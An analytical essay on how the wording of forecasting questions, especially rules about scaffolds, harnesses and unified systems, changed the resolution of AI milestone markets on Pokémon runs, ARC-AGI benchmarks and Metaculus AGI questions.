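Gemini finished the second full run in 406.5 hours and 36,801 actions. If the run continued without a break from 22 May, Gemini won on about 8 June. Bradshaw reported that Zhang had made no further changes, but also relayed user MrCheeze's objection that the map gave "100x as much help" as Claude's pathfinder.

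MrCheeze's main example was the Safari Zone, where the player pays to enter and has only 500 steps to cross several areas and collect two items needed later. He argued that wandering almost at random would never work there, and that no current model could move efficiently enough without being given a map of what it had explored. Even with the map, Gemini needed 17 visits in the first run and five in the second.

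Bradshaw replied that the map was like the note files the rules allowed, because it contained only places Gemini had explored. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Claude decided what to put in its notes and often got it wrong, while a program copied Gemini's map accurately from the game's memory. *Research Notes* (2025), an informal trial of Claude, Gemini and o3 on one basic scaffold, found that maps the models drew themselves were often nonsense, so the program was doing something the models of the time did badly.

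Nobody measured the factor of 100, and MrCheeze presumably didn't mean it literally. Later evidence shows that a strong enough model can manage without such a map. Claude Opus 4.5, released about six months later, got through the Safari Zone in around 8,000 steps using its own notes, according to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026), though this doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have done so.

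Sketchy acknowledged that some people might find the map excessive, but replied that this was still a language model "making its own decisions that beat Pokémon". The market resolved Yes on 10 June.

Sketchy's reply doesn't really answer the objection, because the disputed condition limited how much help programs could give, and Sketchy responded about who made the decisions. MrCheeze had the better argument about the amount of help. But Sketchy had already promised that the run would count, and one trader had bet relying on that promise and said there was "no room for second thoughts". Reversing the decision would have punished people for believing the person in charge of the market.

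Traders had taken the rulings seriously. Between the refusal in May and the formal announcement in June, one purchase of 1,000 units of play money moved the price from 79% to 85%. A second Manifold market, *What will happen during the fourth run of Claude Plays Pokemon?* (2025), used Sketchy's criteria for one of its options, which also resolved Yes. Another option required a run that began after the release of Claude 4, so the run of 17 May would have been too early.

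### Does it matter when the help arrived?

Zhang built the boulder agent because he had watched Gemini struggle with the boulder puzzles. Victory Road is the same every time, so what he learned in the first run was just as useful in the second. He added the agent partway through the first run and included it from the start of the second.

Suppose the scaffold begins as S, and the developer makes changes c₁, c₂ and so on as the model runs into trouble. In the first run, the model starts with S, has S + c₁ after the first change, and has all the changes only near the end. In the second run, it has all of them from the start. If the problem with the first run was the amount of human help, the second should be at least as objectionable.

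A better reason for treating the runs differently is that only a run with a fixed scaffold can show that one system can finish the game. On 2 May nobody knew whether the system that won the last battle could have got through the opening, because an earlier version had played that part. Mid-run help also has no natural limit, so a developer who can wait for each failure and respond to it could end up supplying every difficult decision. Sketchy anticipated this by requiring, in the original text, that the model be able to finish "end to end" after a tweak, and the second run tested whether it could.

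So the distinction is principled if the aim is to find out what a finished system can do, but much less useful for finding out what the model can do. A trader in another market imagined an "AI" that reads the game's random seed from memory and looks up a prepared list of button presses for each of the 256 possible seeds. Everything in that system would be present from the start, so Sketchy's market could exclude it only under the separate limit on ordinary programs.

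Paul Christiano's rule for the Mathematical Olympiad also requires the system to exist beforehand. That requirement works better for the Olympiad because its problems are new each year, whereas Zhang had already seen the whole game.

There is some evidence that Gemini contributed a good deal. Google also reports runs in which a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used the same scaffold. It often failed to find simple paths and progressed much more slowly than 2.5 Pro. If the scaffold had played the game by itself, the choice of model would not have mattered.

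It is harder to say why Gemini's second win took half as long as its first. Zhang had improved the scaffold, but he was also using a newer version of the model. The prompt had changed too, and now told Gemini to play as if it were new to the game. During the first run, Gemini had spent many hours looking for a cup of tea that exists only in the remakes. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026), in *The PokeAgent Challenge*, complain that the early Pokémon runs mixed up model and scaffold in this way, which made it impossible to tell what had produced a success.

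### Other rules, other winners

Another Manifold market, Steve Sokolowski's *Before which date at midnight EDT in 2025 will any model conquer* (2025), offered a series of deadlines for finishing Red or Blue. The same version of a model had to play the whole game. Developers could change the prompt during the run, for example by telling the model to keep eight files of notes instead of four, but nobody could press a button or tell the model to take a specific action.

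Traders asked whether Zhang's hint about the key broke that rule. Sokolowski called it "a really fine line", because a person unaware of the bug might never have got past it either. The instruction to stay on one floor looks like a clearer violation. Gemini disobeyed it, but the rule covers what people tell the model, whether or not the model complies.

If either intervention disqualifies the first run, the second becomes the earliest candidate, and the deadlines from 8 May to 31 May should resolve No instead of Yes. These dates follow from the market's terms in April 2025, before either win, not from a later ruling by Sokolowski. In April, traders gave a 4% chance of success by 8 May.

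The market *Will an LLM other than Claude beat Pokémon Red before Claude does?* (2025) had a more permissive rule about scaffolds. Developers could set up any prompts and tools in advance, as long as the model then played without human help. Gemini's second run might well have met this rule, but Gemini was playing Blue, not the almost identical Red, so the market stayed open for a few more days. It resolved Yes on 12 June, after OpenAI's o3 beat Red in about 388 hours and 18,000 actions with a scaffold similar to Gemini's.

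The action counts are weak evidence of which model played better, because scaffolds differ in what they count as an action and in how many buttons a model can press at once. Karten and colleagues list a later win by GPT-5 in 6,470 steps and ask whether those steps measure the same thing.

Metaculus' *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* (2025) covered only Claude's own stream. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* makes a good argument for that restriction: other projects give their models far more help, so Claude's stream is the better test of progress in the models themselves. But a question about one stream also depends on one company's models and how its developer chooses to run them.

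An early median forecast, from five forecasters, was 13 July 2025. Gemini and o3 had won by then, but Claude had not. When the question closed, Metaculus showed an estimate later than 31 December 2025.

Claude Opus 4.7 beat Pokémon Red in May 2026, in about 325 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra reviews a forecast that used Claude's scaffold as its standard. She writes that the run took about 112,000 steps over several months. This is probably a mix-up, because the step count matches what Opus 4.5 spent in one building, and 325 hours is less than two weeks.

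Claude's scaffold had also changed. Hershey had removed the critic and some visual hints. For Opus 4.7 he added tools for zooming in on the screen and saving screenshots, and he let the model press more buttons per turn. The zoom tool seems to have made little difference, because Opus 4.7 could see the switches in Victory Road without it.

By then, Gemini had won with progressively weaker scaffolds. In about March 2026 it beat Pokémon Blue with a scaffold roughly comparable to Claude's, without the map, the ready-made pathfinder or the boulder agent. Gemini could still write its own pathfinding programs, which some people might consider an advantage and others a fair demonstration of ability.

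A market open to any kind of AI would have resolved much earlier. In February 2025, researchers announced that a small neural network, trained by trial and error on the game, had finished Pokémon Red. A hand-written program called PokeBotBad completed the game in under two hours in 2017, although people disagree about whether it counts as an AI.

Among language models, the rules about scaffolds moved the date most. Disallowing help during the run delayed it by about five weeks, and requiring a scaffold like Claude's delayed it by about nine more months. Naming Claude instead of Gemini then added only about two months. These gaps are approximate, because the models were improving throughout and nobody tried every model with every scaffold.

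| Clause | First qualifying run | Date | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI, even one trained on the game | Small neural network, Red | February 2025 | Rule about training |
| A language model, with scaffold changes and hints allowed during the run | Gemini's first win, Blue | 2 May 2025 | Starting point for the rows below |
| Prompt changes allowed, but no human instruction of specific actions | Gemini's second win, Blue, if the hints disqualify the first | About 8 June 2025, otherwise 2 May | Scaffold rule |
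| No mid-run help with a specific obstacle | Gemini's second win, Blue | About 8 June 2025 | Scaffold rule |
| Any scaffold set up beforehand, but only Red and not Claude | o3, Red | By 12 June 2025 | Game named |
| A scaffold roughly comparable to Claude's | A later Gemini run, Blue | About March 2026 | Scaffold rule |
| Claude's own stream | Claude Opus 4.7, Red | May 2026 | Model named, and the lighter scaffold that came with it |

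## What happens when a benchmark gives different scores with different scaffolds?

In the Pokémon markets, one person had to judge how much help was too much. A question writer can avoid this by asking when an AI will pass a given percentage on a benchmark, a standard test whose scores somebody else publishes. But the question is then subject to the benchmark's rules on cost, memory and tools, and whoever runs the benchmark can change those rules while the question is open.

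The ARC-AGI puzzle tests are a good example. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019. Each of its puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind, and ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, publishes some of the puzzles and hides the rest. It tests commercial models on a *semi-private* set, which is not fully secret because the foundation has to send the puzzles to the companies' servers. It keeps a *private* set for a yearly prize competition.

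### A score that cost too much

Spending more money can raise a benchmark score. In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had a language model write and refine thousands of candidate programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the result as 43%, at a cost of $40,000.

Greenblatt also created Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, a market with several deadlines. Unlike the prize competition, it allowed entrants to use any company's model over the internet. It also limited running costs to roughly $10,000, though Greenblatt said he didn't know how to apply this limit to a private model without a price.

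In December 2024 OpenAI announced such a model, o3. It passed 85%, but a trader pointed out that the run had cost far more than the limit. A cheaper run scored 83% on the public puzzles. The trader who noted how close this was regretted trading before reading the detailed rules. The option for 1 January 2025 resolved No.

Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* resolved to 20 December 2024, the day of the o3 announcement. Its four forecasters' median prediction was July 2026, and the nineteen on a nearly identical question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024), had expected June 2026. Under Metaculus' criteria, o3 reached the milestone about eighteen months earlier than forecasters expected, but nobody had reached it within Greenblatt's cost limit by the end of 2024.

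### Three answers on one day

On 5 December 2025 ARC Prize (2025) reviewed the year's results on ARC-AGI-2:

| System | Score | Cost per puzzle | At least 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prize entry, on the private set | 24% | $0.20 | No |
| Best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro without a refinement scaffold | 31% | $0.81 | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro in a scaffold by the company Poetiq | 54% | About $30 | Yes |

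Poetiq used a *refinement* scaffold, in which the model proposes a solution, software tests it on the worked examples that come with the puzzle, and the model revises it to fix the mistakes. This doesn't require knowing the puzzle's answer. The scaffold raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points at almost forty times the cost. ARC Prize described the refinement scaffolds of the time as domain-specific, but expected companies to eventually build general ones into their products.

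A model in a custom scaffold had reached 50%, but commercial models were still short of it and prize entries were less than halfway there. On 11 December, ARC Prize announced that the commercial model GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 54.2% without Poetiq's help, in a post that a trader quoted on Manifold. Counting custom scaffolds therefore made this milestone only about six days earlier. Prize entries couldn't reach 50% that year because the competition had closed.

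Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* depended only on the prize, and resolved No on 5 December. A trader called bens first thought it covered any AI, then noticed that a winning entry had to be open-source and could spend only about $50 on computing. The stricter rule favored bens, who had bet No. Anyone who bought Yes on the same misreading would have lost, even though two systems had passed 50% by the end of the year.

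The comparison with people also depended on how the human score was defined. ARC Prize gave people a score of 100% on ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize (2025) said at the benchmark's launch that at least two people had solved each puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that the technical paper implies a human score of about 53%. Poetiq's score of 54% was just above that figure but far below the official 100%.

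Forecasters can avoid some of this confusion by naming a leaderboard. Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025) specified the competition's public leaderboard on 31 August 2025, and 124 forecasters gave a median of 24%. The title of a later question, "What will be the highest score achieved on ARC-AGI-2 before 2027?", would fit any row of the table. In the second half of 2026, its median was 96.5% and the middle half of the forecast ran from 94.4% to 98.3%, according to Metaculus. At that level, a scaffold can add only a few points, but the disagreement among forecasters is about that small too.

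### A ruling against one scaffold

The Manifold question *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* had a deadline of April 2026 and originally had no rule about scaffolds. In February, Confluence Labs reported a score of 97.9% on the public puzzles, using a scaffold around Gemini. It was still waiting for an official run on hidden puzzles.

A user called snigus, posting from the creator's account, then ruled that "model" meant a single integrated model, possibly in one general scaffold. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, would be acceptable with a single prompt, but Confluence's scaffold would not, because the company had clearly built it for ARC-AGI.

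A trader called eapache found this "slightly incoherent", because Confluence also used only one model and its scaffold did nothing fundamentally different from Claude Code, which often starts sub-agents of its own. That describes the software fairly, but two scaffolds can work in the same way and still contain very different amounts of advice about the puzzles. To apply the ruling, someone would have to read Confluence's prompts and code, not just list its parts. Snigus conceded that the distinction might be mistaken.

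Manifold's automatic summary made things worse by adding that the model had to reach 90% "without agents", which would contradict the example of Claude Code. The error probably came from snigus's signature on the comment, "[snigus, not agents]", which the summary seems to have turned into a rule. The signature was apparently there because AI agents also posted from the account.

Another trader complained that the updates had changed the question. Snigus defended the interpretation as reasonable, but felt "a bit bad about it" and offered to cover the trader's loss. The market was at 32% in a copy from Manifold made after the ruling, and at 18% in a later copy. Some of that fall would have happened anyway as the deadline approached.

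### A prize that changed its meaning

As background, Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* states that the first open-source system to score at least 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set wins the prize, which was the rule in 2025.

The organisers then changed the grand prize for 2026. An early version of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* gave it to the highest score that year, whatever it was, and offered a separate bonus for scoring 85%. In a later version, ARC Prize awards a $275,000 grand prize to the best written account of a solution, judged on six criteria, and keeps a $150,000 bonus for scoring 85%.

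Under either version, somebody could claim a "Grand Prize" without scoring near 85%. A trader who follows the title should now think Yes is much more likely, while one who follows the background should ignore the grand prize and watch the bonus. The market stood at 45% in one copy, but it's hard to know which event that number describes.

### What the model is allowed to remember

In ARC-AGI-3, the player must discover the controls, rules and goal of each game by playing. The score depends on how many actions the player takes. The Decoder reported at the launch that the basic score for a level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions in a human baseline and a is the number the AI used. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, it gets 1%.

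ARC Prize counts only actions that affect the game, not reasoning or tool calls. This leaves a lot of room for scaffolds to improve scores. A model that can write and run code could build its own copy of a game and try a thousand plans there, and only the moves it finally made in the real game would count.

Even without code, the software around a model can greatly affect its score. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what the company's researchers found when they looked at the attempts.

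Sol reasons privately before each move. The official harness discarded that reasoning after every action and kept only a record of the model's moves and some brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A person in the same position would have to work out the game again before every move, from a list of earlier moves with the beginning missing.

OpenAI changed both settings. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning available on later turns. *Compaction* summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off its start. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI did not report how much each setting contributed. It has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize found an even larger gap when it tested the next model.

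### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses. Its *Standard* harness is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The *Provider Adapter* uses the memory features that a model's own developer designed. For Astra these were retained reasoning, in a form that outsiders can't read, and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the semi-private games:

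| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest effort setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. More effort helped a lot on the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter, perhaps because a model that keeps its conclusions doesn't have to reach them again. The odd result for "low" on the Standard harness may be noise, since ARC Prize uses single runs rather than averages.

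The better score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. On games that Astra solved both ways at the same effort setting, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was 3.66 times faster.

Both harnesses are general scaffolds, because neither contains anything made for these games. A rule allowing "general scaffolds only", like the one snigus adopted, would exclude Confluence but would not determine whether to use the 62.7% or the 99.9% score.

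Much of the news coverage compared the wrong scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the reported jump from 7.8% to 99.9% compared Sol's score on the Standard harness with Astra's on the adapter. The fair comparison is 7.8% with 62.7%, which is still a large improvement. TNW admitted making the same mistake in an earlier report.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third scaffold, PRO-LONG, which let it run code. For a maze with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. These are specialised tools, but the model made them itself, like the self-written game player that might conflict with Metaculus's unity clause. ARC Prize treats the result as the performance of the model and its tools together, because its human testers had no code interpreter.

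### Should everyone use the same harness?

ARC Prize supports the Standard harness because it gives every model the same information through the same interface. If each company uses its own memory system, a difference in score could come from the model or from the memory system. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, choosing for itself what to write down.

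OpenAI replies that its models learn to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and that its products preserve that access. By this argument, a generic harness tests a model under conditions few users will encounter. It may also favor some companies' models, because a model trained to leave good notes will see a smaller drop in its score when the harness deletes everything except the notes.

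Which setup to use depends on what a forecaster wants to know. The Standard harness is useful for ranking models despite its oddities, but the adapter is a much better guide to what a customer can get done, since any developer can use the same features. Because those features come with the model, the system that scored 99.9% is not very different from the product on sale, though TNW objects that the system was assembled while the product is a model.

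Results with the adapter also more plausibly reflect the model's own ability than Gemini's Pokémon results with the map did, because the adapter mostly preserves what the model already thought, while a program drew the map. The comparison with people supports the same view, because ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* aims to give humans and machines the same procedure, and no human tester had to forget their reasoning after each move. However, nobody outside OpenAI can check what the retained reasoning contains.

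### The current policy

ARC Prize's policy is to report both scores, with labels, on two leaderboards. The *verified* leaderboard covers models, mostly from large commercial providers, that the foundation has tested on hidden puzzles. In these tests, tools such as code execution are off by default, and web search stays off so that puzzles can't leak. The *community* leaderboard accepts general-purpose systems from anybody, but most of its scores are self-reported and come from public puzzles.

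On the community leaderboard, scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games range from 5.2% to 100%. The entries may use different models, so scaffolds may not explain the whole range. A general agent with memory and code execution scored the 5.2%, so adding tools doesn't guarantee a good result. ARC Prize itself submitted a "Human Intelligence Harness", which it describes as having as much human intelligence as possible built in. It scored 95.3%, which presumably reflects its builders' intelligence more than any model's ability.

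A question that accepted self-reported scores could have resolved much sooner than one that required verification. The first public-set score above 50% on the community leaderboard is dated 13 March 2026, about six months before Astra. Public scores are also a poor guide to hidden ones. The two sets differ in difficulty, and although ARC Prize says that the public games are harder, Sol did better on them than on the benchmark as a whole.

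The policy caps the cost of each run at $10,000, and the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* say that only systems below that amount appear. But all twelve of Astra's runs in the table above cost more, from $17,332 to $49,791, so the foundation evidently made an exception. If a forecaster copied the cap into a question, as Greenblatt did for ARC-AGI-1, Astra wouldn't qualify.

### Markets whose test changed

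The scoring of ARC-AGI-3 changed on 14 April 2026, when several Manifold markets were already open. At first, the human baseline for each level was the second-best of about ten players, and no level could score more than 100%. ARC Prize announced in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that the baseline would be the median player instead, and that a level could score up to 115%.

The foundation gave two reasons. A single lucky person could set an unreasonable standard for a level, and a player who beat the baseline almost everywhere could still finish below 100% because of one bad level. Suppose the baseline is 20 actions on each of two equally weighted levels, and a player takes 8 on the first and 25 on the second, for a total of 33 against a baseline of 40. The first level earns the maximum score and the second earns (20/25)² = 64%, so the average is 82% under the old cap and 89.5%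 under the new one. A Manifold trader described a real case in which 469 actions against a baseline of 577 scored only 76.6%.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) shows that 15 of the games received new versions on the same day. This changed the test somewhat for anyone with an open bet on a score.

Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* used the verified leaderboard. When the scoring rules changed, the market's creator was "pretty annoyed", because people had traded on the original meaning of the score. The creator would have preferred to apply the old rules, but ARC Prize doesn't publish results on the hidden games in enough detail for anyone to recalculate scores under them, so the market adopted the new rules.

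ARC Prize estimated that the change affects scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI. If that holds for Astra, it would also have scored above 50% under the old rules. But ARC Prize made this estimate when frontier models scored close to zero, and a change of baseline could move a strong player's score by more. Astra meets the market's condition before 2027 with either harness. Traders had given that outcome a 52% chance.

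Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* raised the issue of scaffolds more directly. Its creator, eapache, had objected to snigus's ruling two months earlier. Now eapache leaned towards counting only a relatively "plain" language model, and admitted to having argued against that before.

The reason was that a simple scaffold had reportedly raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to about 80% on the public games. eapache worried that if such results counted, the market would become a race to submit a benchmark-specific scaffold for verification. One trader replied that nobody could define "scaffolding" objectively, so the lab that made the underlying model should get the credit. Another wanted to rely on the leaderboard alone, trusting ARC Prize to reject systems that had won through a trick.

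OpenAI's model Astra scored above 50% with the Standard harness, which is about as plain as a scaffold for an interactive game can be. If Astra was the first verified model to do so, both sides of the argument would resolve the market to OpenAI.

The choice of harness matters far more in Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?*. It resolves Yes if any model "scores at or above the human baseline" during 2026, and the benchmark's creators do the evaluation. Before the scoring change, traders had argued about what this meant, because ARC Prize defined the baseline as 100% although most people scored less. OpenAI later estimated the average tester's score at 48%. When the rules changed, one trader sold a bet on No while still thinking that No would probably win.

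Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the adapter, so it fell short of 100% on both. But the benchmark's creators wrote that Astra "surpasses the human baseline in action efficiency", because in its adapter run at maximum effort it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Traders who hold Yes can quote that sentence, and they have the better case on the spirit of the question, since a typical person would do much worse than Astra. However, the word "scores" in the question favours No.

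### Where the harness decides the answer

If a benchmark gives a score of L with the plainer scaffold and H with the fuller one, the choice of scaffold decides any question whose threshold is above L and no higher than H. The table applies this to two common thresholds, 50% and the 85% that ARC Prize used for its bonus.

| Comparison | L | H | Does it decide 50%? | Does it decide 85%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
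| Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, without and with Poetiq's scaffold | 31% | 54% | Yes | No, both fail |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, before and after OpenAI's two settings | 13.3% | 38.3% | No, both fail | No, both fail |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, best run on each harness | 62.7% | 99.9% | No, both pass | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, medium effort | 38.6% | 98.4% | Yes | Yes |

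The two markets with a 50% threshold therefore avoided a dispute partly by luck. It also helped that they allowed any effort setting, because Astra passed 50% on the Standard harness only at the three highest settings. If their creators had chosen 85% or specified medium effort, traders would have had to argue about which of ARC Prize's two scores counted.

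## How much does the wording change forecasts and resolution dates?

A clause requiring a unified system or limiting scaffolds changes a question's resolution date only if it excludes the system that would otherwise have settled the question. A stricter clause can therefore delay resolution but never bring it forward. The length of the delay depends on which systems people build, and there is limited evidence on how far forecasters allow for it.

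### The last test and the first system

Let t(s, i) be the date on which somebody first shows that system s passes test i, or infinity if nobody ever does. Without a unity clause, any system can pass any test, and the question resolves when the last test falls:

T_any = max over tests i of ( min over systems s of t(s, i) )

With a unity clause, each system has its own finishing date, which is when it passes the last of its tests. The question resolves when the first system finishes:

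T_one = min over systems s of ( max over tests i of t(s, i) )

Here are some invented dates for the four tests in Metaculus's easier AGI question, 3479:

| System | Turing test | Winograd schemas | SAT | Montezuma's Revenge | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 2025 | 2023 | 2023 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Game-playing network | Never | Never | Never | 2026 | Never |
| General agent | 2028 | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 |
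| First pass by any system | 2025 | 2023 | 2023 | 2026 | |

The clause delays the question's resolution from 2026, when the game-playing network explores the last room, to 2028, when the general agent qualifies.

T_one cannot be earlier than T_any, because the first system to pass every test also meets the weaker condition that at least one system has passed each test.

The two dates can be equal, though. Both would be 2028 in the table if nobody had built the game-playing network. The unity clause delays resolution only if a specialist system passes the hardest test before a generalist does. No system is known to have explored all 24 rooms of the real game within the 100 hours that question 3479 allows, so the clause probably hasn't delayed that question yet. It could delay the harder question, 5121, if a robotics company builds the model car before a general system can.

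A more permissive rule about scaffolds lets more systems qualify, so it can make the resolution date earlier but not later. The size of the effect varies widely. Requiring a scaffold like Claude's delayed the Pokémon result by about nine months, while allowing custom scaffolds brought the 50% mark on ARC-AGI-2 forward by only about six days.

### Forecasting the person who resolves the question

When a clause is ambiguous, forecasters have to predict the ruling as well as the event. Let F₁(d) be the chance that the event happens by deadline d under the first reading, F₂(d) the chance under the second, and w the chance that the resolver adopts the first. The forecast should then be

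P(d) = w × F₁(d) + (1 − w) × F₂(d)

Suppose a yes/no question asks whether an AI will finish a certain game by the end of 2027. A forecaster thinks the chance is 70% if hand-made tools count and 20% if they don't. She has no idea which reading will apply, so she gives each a 50% chance, and her forecast is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%. The question's author then comments that hand-made tools will probably count. The forecaster raises the chance of that reading to 90%, and her forecast becomes 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 20% = 65%.

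The forecast rises 20 points with no news about AI, and on a price chart this would look just like the reaction to a new model. With two readings, the size of the jump is the change in w multiplied by the gap between the event's chances under each reading, here 0.4 × 50 points. If the forecaster had given the event about the same chance under both readings, the author's comment would hardly have changed the forecast.

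The median of a date question can move much more abruptly. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the lenient reading spreads its probability evenly over 2027 and 2028, and the strict reading spreads it evenly over the eight years from 2033 to 2040. A forecaster who gives the lenient reading a 55% chance has a median in October 2028. If that chance falls to 45%, the median jumps to September 2033. A ten-point change in confidence about the ruling moves the median by nearly five years because neither reading gives any chance of resolution from 2029 to 2032. On a yes/no question with an end-of-2028 deadline, the same forecaster's answer would fall only from 55% to 45%.

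The formula also applies to a crowd in which each member assumes one reading of the question. If half of them say 70% and half say 20%, the average is 45%, even though none of them believes that 45% is the right forecast.

### The two medians since 2020

Old copies of Metaculus's pages, and articles and posts from the time, give a rough history of its two AGI questions. Leong (2022), in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, and readers who commented on the post give several early figures without the question's number, but the dates fit question 3479. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives both questions' medians for 31 October 2022. The Decoder published *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* in 2023, no later than July, when the Lifeboat blog reposted it.

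| When | Median for 3479 | Median for 5121 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not yet open | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – | Comment on Leong |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – | Comment on Leong |
| About early 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| April 2022 | 2036 | – | Leong |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| By July 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
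| 28 January 2025 | December 2026 | – | Metaculus |
| 22 February 2025 | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| 18 July 2025 | May 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| 26 February 2026 | – | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

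The "early 2022" row is approximate. The Decoder described those figures as about a year old, and they fit the level just before the drop in April 2022.

The earliest numbers deserve little weight, because only about 20 people had made forecasts at the start. Changes in who was forecasting remained a problem later. When the median fell by six years in April 2022, a commenter on Leong's post noticed that the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month. If every forecast counted equally and all 70 newcomers chose early dates, the median would have moved to roughly the 107th-earliest of the original 284 forecasts, or about the 38th percentile, even if none of the original forecasters had changed their minds. Leong attributed the drop to recent AI papers, which is also plausible, but nobody separated the two effects.

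Between January and October 2025, the median forecast for question 3479 moved ten months later, even though AI improved quickly that year. Forecasters may have noticed the limit on SAT exams and the Atari game, which would suggest that wording affects forecasts, but the shift alone doesn't establish this.

A simpler explanation is that time passed without the question resolving. In January 2025 the community gave a 25% chance of resolution by 10 September 2025. By 30 October, forecasters knew this hadn't happened. If they had learned nothing else, their new median would be the date at which the old forecast reached 25% + 75%/2 = 62.5%. That date lies between the old median of December 2026 and the old upper quartile of October 2029. The actual new median, October 2027, is early in that range, so the wait alone can account for the whole delay.

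Question 5121 comes closer to testing the effect of wording, because Metaculus dropped the 75% minimum for each MMLU subject some time between February 2025 and February 2026. Making a test easier can't delay resolution, but the median forecast moved from April 2030 to April 2033, so other factors outweighed any effect of the edit. The edit may well have had no effect, since the question resolves only when a system has passed all its tests, and hardly anyone expects MMLU to be the last one passed.

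The median for 5121 then returned to November 2030 within months, with no known change to the question's text. One forum user fitted a line to the 5121 medians, found that they were falling by about 5.5 years per calendar year, and calculated that the median would match the current date in October 2025. Starting the line in 2022 instead gave 31 October 2023.

Comparing the two questions with each other is more useful, because the forecasts come from one platform and many of the same people probably answered both. Both questions have the unity clause, so the gap between their forecasts reflects their different tests, mainly the model car and the harder Turing test. The gap was almost 15 years in about early 2022, 12 years in October 2022, under six years in 2023 and a little over three years in late 2026.

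The effect of wording therefore depends on how fast forecasters expect progress to be. One additional hard test can add a decade when they expect slow progress, but adds little when they expect fast progress, because they think systems will pass the harder test soon after the easier one. By late 2026, uncertainty about the answer to question 5121 was considerably larger than the gap between the forecasts for the two questions. The middle half of its forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

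### The same criteria on another platform

Manifold's mirror of question 5121 is meant to resolve exactly as Metaculus does, so the rules should not explain any difference between the two forecasts. In Manifold's April 2025 copy, the expected date was early 2036, about six years after the Metaculus median from that February. The expected date was the same in the December 2025 copy and only about four months later in the April 2026 copy, although the Metaculus median had moved by years in the meantime.

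Manifold shows a mean date, while Metaculus shows a median. Manifold's range runs to 2100, and a small chance of a very late date moves a mean much more than a median. With the most recent Metaculus quartiles for question 5121, the mean would be about 2036 if the latest quarter of outcomes averaged 2055. So people who agreed completely about AI could produce both Metaculus's 2030 and Manifold's 2036. Manifold's mirror of the question also has only 23 traders, and its page still includes the MMLU minimum that Metaculus removed. That minimum could account for the six-year gap only if traders expected AI systems to struggle with multiple-choice questions for a long time.

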